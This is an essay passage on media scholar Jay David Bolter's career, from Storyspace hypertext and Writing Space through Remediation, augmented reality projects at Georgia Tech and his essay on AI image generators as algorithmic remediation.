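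Bolter called the new practice topographic writing. Topography once meant describing a place in words and later came to mean mapping it, and he wanted both senses. He describes hypertext as "a writing with places, spatially realized topics". Bolter, a classicist, is playing on the origin of "topic" in the Greek *topos*, "place". A printed book can contain a tree in its table of contents and a network in its cross-references, but its pages stay in one sequence. In Storyspace, the writer can see and rearrange both structures, and the reader can move through them.

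Bolter also used literary theory. Critics such as Wolfgang Iser and Stanley Fish had argued that readers help make the meaning of a text, and deconstructionists had argued that no text has a stable meaning. Hypertext seemed to put these ideas into practice, because its readers choose a path and the text itself varies.

In his 2016 interview, Bolter described this approach as "innocent opportunistic". He believed the comparison, but he also chose it because theory was the common language of the literary scholars he hoped to persuade. They found it reductive, and he came to think they were partly right. Talk of the death of the author or the instability of the text was ironic because printed books have named authors and fixed words. Calling a text unstable is no longer surprising if its words really do change on a screen.

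Burdick, writing in the design magazine *Emigre*, objected that Bolter claimed electronic writing would join words and images, yet used mostly scientific charts and diagrams as examples of visual argument and ignored comics, magazines and film. Bolter had also issued the book as a Storyspace hypertext on disk. Burdick clicked through it for about two hours and felt trapped in "an anemic textual void". A reviewer on The Victorian Web asked why the disk left out the map, text search and other navigation aids, when Bolter clearly knew the history of such devices and Storyspace could provide them.

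The second edition came out in 2001 with a new subtitle, *Computers, Hypertext, and the Remediation of Print*. In the preface, which Newbold quotes in *A Review of Writing Space*, Bolter says that the World Wide Web had made much of the first edition "obsolete". He cut back the history and wrote more about the Web, the growing importance of images and video, and how electronic texts borrow from printed ones, an idea he had developed with Richard Grusin between the two editions.

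He also dropped his critique of artificial intelligence and the chapter on the mind as a writing space. In 1991 he had written that symbols on a computer seem to extend "a network of ideas in the mind itself". By the time of the Christopher interview, he called himself agnostic about whether linked or linear thinking is more natural, because people have to learn to write both kinds of text. He told Barnet in 2011 that he had never believed hypertext was more than a metaphor for the mind. The 1991 sentence, even with its "seem", suggests he once found the metaphor more persuasive.

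In the new edition, Bolter answers critics such as Christina Haas, who had accused him of treating technology as a force that acts on a culture from outside. Lasch had made a similar objection to *Turing's Man*. Bolter agrees that a technology of writing includes the social habits of the people who use it, but he still thinks material properties matter, as Newbold notes in *The Materiality of Literacy*. The form of a printed book, for instance, encourages people to read from beginning to end. This is a more careful position than the one Burdick found in the first edition, in which materials "determine" what people can write.

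### The Web and the survival of Storyspace

Bolter came close to describing the Web in the 1991 edition of *Writing Space*. Newbold, in *The Web as Writing Space*, quotes a passage from it about databases merging into a universal network "until all writers occupy a single vast space". Yet Bolter admitted in 2016 that he hadn't appreciated the importance of the Web until it was well under way.

The Web's links were cruder than Storyspace's. An ordinary Web link has no guard field, so when the publisher W. W. Norton put *afternoon* online in 1997, a programmer had to write special software to make the conditions work. Bolter prepared the data structure and coded the text for that edition. He told Barnet that the Web had "compromised on the vision of hypertext". But he had also told Christopher that the genius of the Web lay in its simple links, which everyone could understand, and in allowing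 anyone with access to a server to publish. He estimated that Storyspace had never had more than a few thousand users.

In 2016 Bolter said, "The kind of literary hypertext culture we were envisioning never happened." He mainly blamed the literary world, which he considered more conservative than the art world. Even in the 1990s, he said, serious writers could not imagine giving up a fixed text and their control over it. That explanation doesn't account for readers like Burdick, who came to hypertext willing to be impressed and found it dull. Bernstein, who had more reason than most to defend the form, offers a simpler one. In a 2026 interview by Desai and Larsen in *Where Are the Hypertexts Now?*, he says hypertexts turned out to be harder to write and to read than their supporters had expected.

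A small literature grew up around the program. Eastgate published Stuart Moulthrop's *Victory Garden*, set during the Gulf War, and Shelley Jackson's *Patchwork Girl*, in which the reader pieces together a female Frankenstein's monster. Bernstein kept these works readable by rewriting Storyspace several times, and none of Bolter's Pascal code remains. Arellano's *Storyspace* (2025) dates the Windows version to 1992, the second version to 2003 and the third to 2015. Eastgate's *Storyspace* page offers version 3 for the Macintosh, which supports old files and the original guard fields. In the 2026 interview, Bernstein said a fourth version was coming.

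## Georgia Tech: the Wesley Chair, the later books and the collaborators

Bolter left Chapel Hill in 1991, the year *Writing Space* came out, for a professorship in Georgia Tech's School of Literature, Communication and Culture. Kirschenbaum (1999) wrote in *Media, Genealogy, History* that the school had perhaps done more than any other academic department to remake itself around the study of new media. In 1993 Bolter also became a joint professor in the College of Computing; at Chapel Hill he had been only an adjunct in computer science. According to his CV, he joined the Modern Language Association in 1989, the Association for Computing Machinery in 1993 and the College Art Association in 2000.

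Bolter became Wesley Professor of New Media in 2000. James and Mary Wesley, philanthropists from Atlanta, funded the chair, whose holder does research and teaches in the school, according to Georgia Tech's *Brian Magerko Appointed James and Mary Wesley Chair for New Media Studies*. The couple had established a research centre in 1997 to study new media in education, design, art and culture, as Georgia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2016) records, and Bolter became its co-director.

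In April 2002 Bolter won the Distinguished Professor Award, the university's highest honour for faculty. He was the first winner from its liberal arts college, according to Georgia Tech's *Literature, Communication and Culture Professor Jay Bolter to give Summer Commencement Address* (2002). The winner speaks at the summer graduation, and Bolter planned to tell some 922 graduates that digital information matters in the physical and social world as well as in "some amorphous cyberspace".

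Bolter still held the chair in December 2023, when he said in Georgia Tech's *If ‘New Media’ Isn’t New Anymore… What’s Next?* (2023) that the phrase "new media" was old, even though it was in his title. "What's new media today isn't new media tomorrow", he explained. He has since retired, and Georgia Tech's *Faculty* directory listed him as professor emeritus in August 2026. Brian Magerko, who studies how people and artificial intelligence can create things together, took up the chair on 1 August 2026. (One Georgia Tech profile page still gave the chair to Bolter later that month, apparently because nobody had updated it.)

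### Remediation

In his first years at Georgia Tech, Bolter worked on virtual reality, in which a headset surrounds the user with computer graphics. He co-wrote two short articles on it in 1994 and 1995 with colleagues including the computer scientist Larry Hodges. The ideal headset would make its wearer forget the equipment, unlike Storyspace, which kept its map in front of the writer.

Richard Grusin, a colleague in the school, was interested in the kind of medium that people do notice. In *Remediation*, Bolter and Grusin trace their collaboration to September 1994, when Bolter sat in on Grusin's graduate seminar about the history of multimedia. They later taught the course together. In May 1996 a student, Sandra Beaudin, was writing about "repurposing", the reuse of material from one medium in another, and Grusin offered "remediation" as a more complicated idea. He seems to have forgotten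 this until Bolter, who had heard about it from Beaudin, reminded him. They began writing that summer, by email, while Grusin was teaching in Oxford and Bolter was in Atlanta watching the Olympics on television.

Bolter and Grusin define remediation as the representation of one medium in another, and they think two opposite wishes drive it. Immediacy is the wish for a medium to disappear and leave people in the presence of what it shows, as with a webcam on a mountain in the Canadian Rockies. Hypermediacy is the wish for media to be visible and to multiply, as on a website of the time where visitors could choose three webcams and watch them side by side. Both wishes are much older than computers. In the seventeenth century, Pieter Saenredam used perspective to make viewers feel they were inside a Dutch church, and medieval scribes decorated capital letters until they were pictures as well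 as text.

The book's example of a flight simulator shows how the two wishes reinforce each other. The game offers immediacy by showing players what it is like to be a pilot. But the screen is full of dials to read and switches to flip while flying the plane. These instruments make the player feel present in the cockpit, because a real pilot also works an interface. If the designers removed them to give a clearer view of the sky, the game would feel less like flying.

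Something similar happens in television news. Princess Diana's funeral took place in the middle of the night for American viewers, so CBS replayed the ceremony later in the morning, while the procession was still carrying her body to its burial place. To show both, the producers split the screen into two windows. Each window brought viewers closer to an event, but together they also drew attention to the broadcast itself. Kirschenbaum adds that CBS could count on viewers being used to windows from their computers. If so, television was borrowing from a newer medium. CNN's website, meanwhile, was borrowing its sense of immediacy from CNN's live newscasts.

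The media theorist Marshall McLuhan had already said that the first content of a new medium is an older medium. Bolter and Grusin develop this into an account of rivalry, in which each medium is presented as an improvement on the others and older media change in response. This also departs from *Turing's Man*, where a single machine gives each age its picture of the world, because in *Remediation* no medium plays its cultural role in isolation from other media or from social and economic forces.

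The Media Ecology Association gave the book its Lewis Mumford Award in 2001. Kirschenbaum, who reviewed it in 1999, also thought it important. He praised the argument that the computer game *Myst* feels realistic because it borrows from Hollywood film, and he found the central idea so easy to grasp that readers might start seeing remediation everywhere. But he thought the chapters on individual media were thin. The one on virtual reality has only seven pages, and the discussion of the video game *Pong* omits who programmed it and when.

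Kirschenbaum's larger complaint was about method. Bolter and Grusin call their account a genealogy, a term from the philosopher Michel Foucault, who used it to mean patient work on documents. Kirschenbaum wanted to see the technical reports behind CNN's changing screens and interviews with its executives. He would have preferred a detailed study of one file format, such as JPEG, or of one program. He later did this sort of work himself, on the correspondence about Storyspace.

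Bolter and Grusin had partly answered Kirschenbaum in advance by writing that they could not hope to explore the genealogy of remediation in detail and would concentrate on current media in North America. His criticism is fair where the book explains why producers did something, because a resemblance between two screens cannot establish motive. It is weaker against the claim that the resemblance exists. Kirschenbaum himself thought the book's paired pictures, such as those of CNN in 1980 and 1997, showed that the core idea was right.

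*Invention as the Mother of Necessity*, a review in the online journal Kairos, makes a different criticism, which concerns the film *Strange Days*. Bolter and Grusin open *Remediation* with this film, in which a dealer sells recordings that play directly into the customer's brain, and use it to illustrate the two wishes. According to the review, they pay little attention to why the film shows so many media, including its irony about the wish for immediacy and its social message. This is a fair criticism of a book about culture, and Bolter's next book dealt much more directly with what artists are trying to do.

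### Windows and Mirrors and The Digital Plenitude

Bolter wrote *Windows and Mirrors* (2003) with Diane Gromala, another colleague in the school. The book applies the two wishes to software design. Specialists in human-computer interaction generally wanted an interface to be a window, which users look through without noticing it. Graphic designers were more willing to make it a mirror, which shows users something about themselves and the technology. Bolter and Gromala call the belief that a good interface must always be invisible "the myth of transparency". They recommend that interfaces alternate between window and mirror, and they use digital art as their main evidence because art draws attention to its medium.

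In the 2016 interview, the media scholar Roberto Simanowski objected that readers want letters to be invisible so that they can think about what a text means, and he asked Bolter why a computer should be different. Bolter replied that people do not want their technology to disappear. They buy an iPhone partly because it is beautiful, and they show it to others. He added that print has always had its "mirrors", works that draw attention to the medium, such as artists' books and advertisements, and that people become aware of the medium again each time they switch between windows or apps.

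The iPhone is a weak example, because someone can admire the phone as an object and still want its software to be unobtrusive. The point about switching is better, since it concerns what people notice while they use the screen. But it shows only that computers are often visible in practice. A designer could accept that and still see each interruption as a fault to fix.

By 2016 Bolter was claiming less for the book. He described its two opposing camps as ends of a spectrum and called Facebook's templates a "messy compromise" between information and spectacle. Simanowski asked whether he would put art at the centre of media literacy if he were minister of education. Bolter said no, because there was no longer a standard that everyone accepted, and the critical art he had praised in 2003 mattered only to a particular community.

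This was the subject of the book he was then writing, *The Digital Plenitude: The Decline of Elite Culture and the Rise of New Media* (2019). In the interview, he described the book as bringing together two developments of the later twentieth century, the spread of digital media and the end of a shared belief in "Culture with a capital c", a hierarchy that ranked literature and the fine arts above film, rock music and comics. The hierarchy was already breaking down in the 1950s and 1960s, when there were computers but no digital media, so Bolter does not blame the internet for its collapse. He thinks digital media gave the resulting mixture a place to grow. A plenitude of communities, each with its own standards, has now replaced the cultural centre.

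Close reading is one of his examples. He thinks critics such as Nicholas Carr, who argues that the internet is making people less reflective, are right that most people on social media do not read closely. But literary scholars still practise close reading and require it of anyone who wants to join them. In Bolter's view, it has lost its claim to be the most important kind of reading.

Simanowski doubted that the communities would keep overlapping and competing, as Bolter said they did. Other scholars feared that digital media were sorting people into echo chambers, where they no longer argued about values. Simanowski asked whether "anything goes" now meant "mind your own business".

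Bolter answered that the collapse looks different from different places. Many communities still have a centre of their own and see chaos when they look outside it. He did not believe any policy could guide the process. People could still act coherently on their own community's standards, but they had to understand that outside it their discourse "isn't necessarily going to make much sense".

This concedes most of the objection. If arguments make sense only within a community, communities can compete for attention or money, but they can hardly debate each other. That may be tolerable in music, where fans of opera and heavy metal can ignore one another. It is a more serious problem in politics, which Bolter also included among the fields that had lost their hierarchy, because people who share no standards still have to live under the same laws.

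### Augmented reality

While writing these books, Bolter also helped build software, as he had with Storyspace. His main partner was Blair MacIntyre of the College of Computing, with whom he directed the Augmented Environments Lab. Augmented reality (AR) lays computer images, sound or text over a person's view of the physical world. In 2002 Bolter described an AR system they were designing for museums. A visitor wearing a headset would walk through the exhibition with a virtual historical figure who talked about her own past.

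AR combines the two wishes described in *Remediation*. The visitor still sees the real room, and the companion seems to be present in it but is plainly an addition. The project also continues Bolter's interest in attaching words to places, though the museum visitor would reach the words by walking. In 2004 Bolter, MacIntyre and Maribeth Gandy gave a paper called "Presence and the Aura of Meaningful Places".

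*Three Angry Men* (2003) used AR for drama. The paper on it calls the project an experiment in "point-of-view drama", and in a journal article the same year, MacIntyre and Bolter described the form as a single narrative with multiple points of view. The project's title alludes to *Twelve Angry Men*, in which jurors argue over a murder case. A jury suits this form because its members have heard the same evidence and disagree about what it means. The approach also resembles that of hypertext fiction.

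Bolter's CV gives his share of the work on most of the AR papers:

| Paper | Year | Listed authors | Bolter's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ghosts in the Machine", on putting video actors into an AR system | 2001 | 4 | 20% |
| "Alice's Adventures in New Media", on interactive narrative | 2001 | 3 | 20% |
| "Augmented Reality as a New Media Experience" | 2001 | 4 | 20% |
| "Three Angry Men" | 2003 | 10 | 20% |
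| "DART", on a toolkit for trying out AR designs quickly | 2004 | 4 | 5% |
| A demonstration of capture and playback for prototyping | 2004 | 4 | 5% |
| "OSGAR", on graphics software that allows for uncertain positions | 2004 | 3, without Bolter | 5% |

As with Storyspace, he doesn't explain the figures. He claims credit for a fifth of each paper about stories or media and a twentieth of each paper about tools. His fifth of *Three Angry Men* is twice an equal share among ten authors. He had written much of the Storyspace code himself, but in the AR work he probably contributed mainly ideas about drama and media and left most of the engineering to MacIntyre, Gandy and their students.

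Bolter and MacIntyre later wrote *Reality Media* (2021) with Maria Engberg of Malmö University, who was also an affiliate researcher at Georgia Tech. They use the term "reality media" for media that place a layer between people and their perception of the world. AR and virtual reality are the latest of these, after film and television, according to Georgia Tech's *Bolter Co-authors Book on Augmented and Virtual Reality in Contemporary Media Culture* (2021). They also planned a digital version of the book, in which readers would visit virtual rooms containing texts, videos and 3D models. Bolter had similarly issued *Writing Space* as a hypertext thirty years earlier.

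### Image generators and the shield of Achilles

*AI Generative Art as Algorithmic Remediation* (Bolter, 2023) extended the idea to programs that make pictures from a typed description. The essay accompanied a collection by other scholars on the subject. Much of the public debate was about whether such a program is an artist or only an artist's tool. Bolter proposed a third possibility, that the whole process of building the model and producing images from it is a medium.

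He gives two reasons for thinking that this medium depends on remediation. Its makers train it on paintings, drawings and photographs collected from the web. They also train it on the captions, so every picture it produces comes from both words and images. One public collection, LAION, contained more than five billion image-caption pairs in 2022. Hip-hop producers and video remixers also reuse other people's work, but they choose and arrange each piece themselves. A person who types a prompt does much less, so Bolter calls the process algorithmic remediation.

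Bolter also draws on the comparison with remix in his view of copyright. Artists had already sued the makers of several image generators for using their work without permission. He expected a legal settlement, perhaps with payments to artists, but thought everyday practice would settle separately. Music sampling has elaborate legal rules, but most amateurs ignore them, and rights holders rarely pursue works that make little money.

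Bolter used an example from Homer to examine how words and images are related. The passage in the *Iliad* about the shield that a god makes for Achilles is the standard first example of ekphrasis, a vivid description in words of a scene or a work of art. As often in ekphrasis, the object never existed, and the poet is showing that language can compete with the visual arts.

In February 2023 Bolter searched LAION for "the shield of Achilles as described by Homer in the Iliad" and found pictures and book covers. He then gave the same phrase to DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which produced four pictures that all shared some formal features with Homer's shield. The one he found most compelling also contained shapes that looked like letters but did not form words. He wondered whether they were a blend of "Homer", "Achilles" and "Iliad", and whether this is what happens to language when a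 model absorbs it.

The test is better evidence for remediation than for ekphrasis. Bolter mentioned Homer's description in his prompt but quoted none of it, so DALL·E 2 had to rely on what it had learned from earlier pictures and captions. He would have had to include Homer's lines to test whether words alone could produce the shield. The strange lettering is also weaker evidence than it seemed, because garbled text was a common fault of image generators at the time and newer ones can produce legible words.

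Bolter ends with two terms from the theorist W. J. T. Mitchell. Ekphrastic hope is the hope that a description could produce a perfect image, and Bolter finds it in OpenAI's cheerful advice on writing prompts. Ekphrastic fear is the fear that this might work, leaving words with no role of their own. He compares it to the backlash against image generators, whose opponents worry about more than lost income. He sees the ultimate threat as the arts and crafts ceasing to be independent human activities. He thinks the future will almost certainly fall between the hope and the fear.
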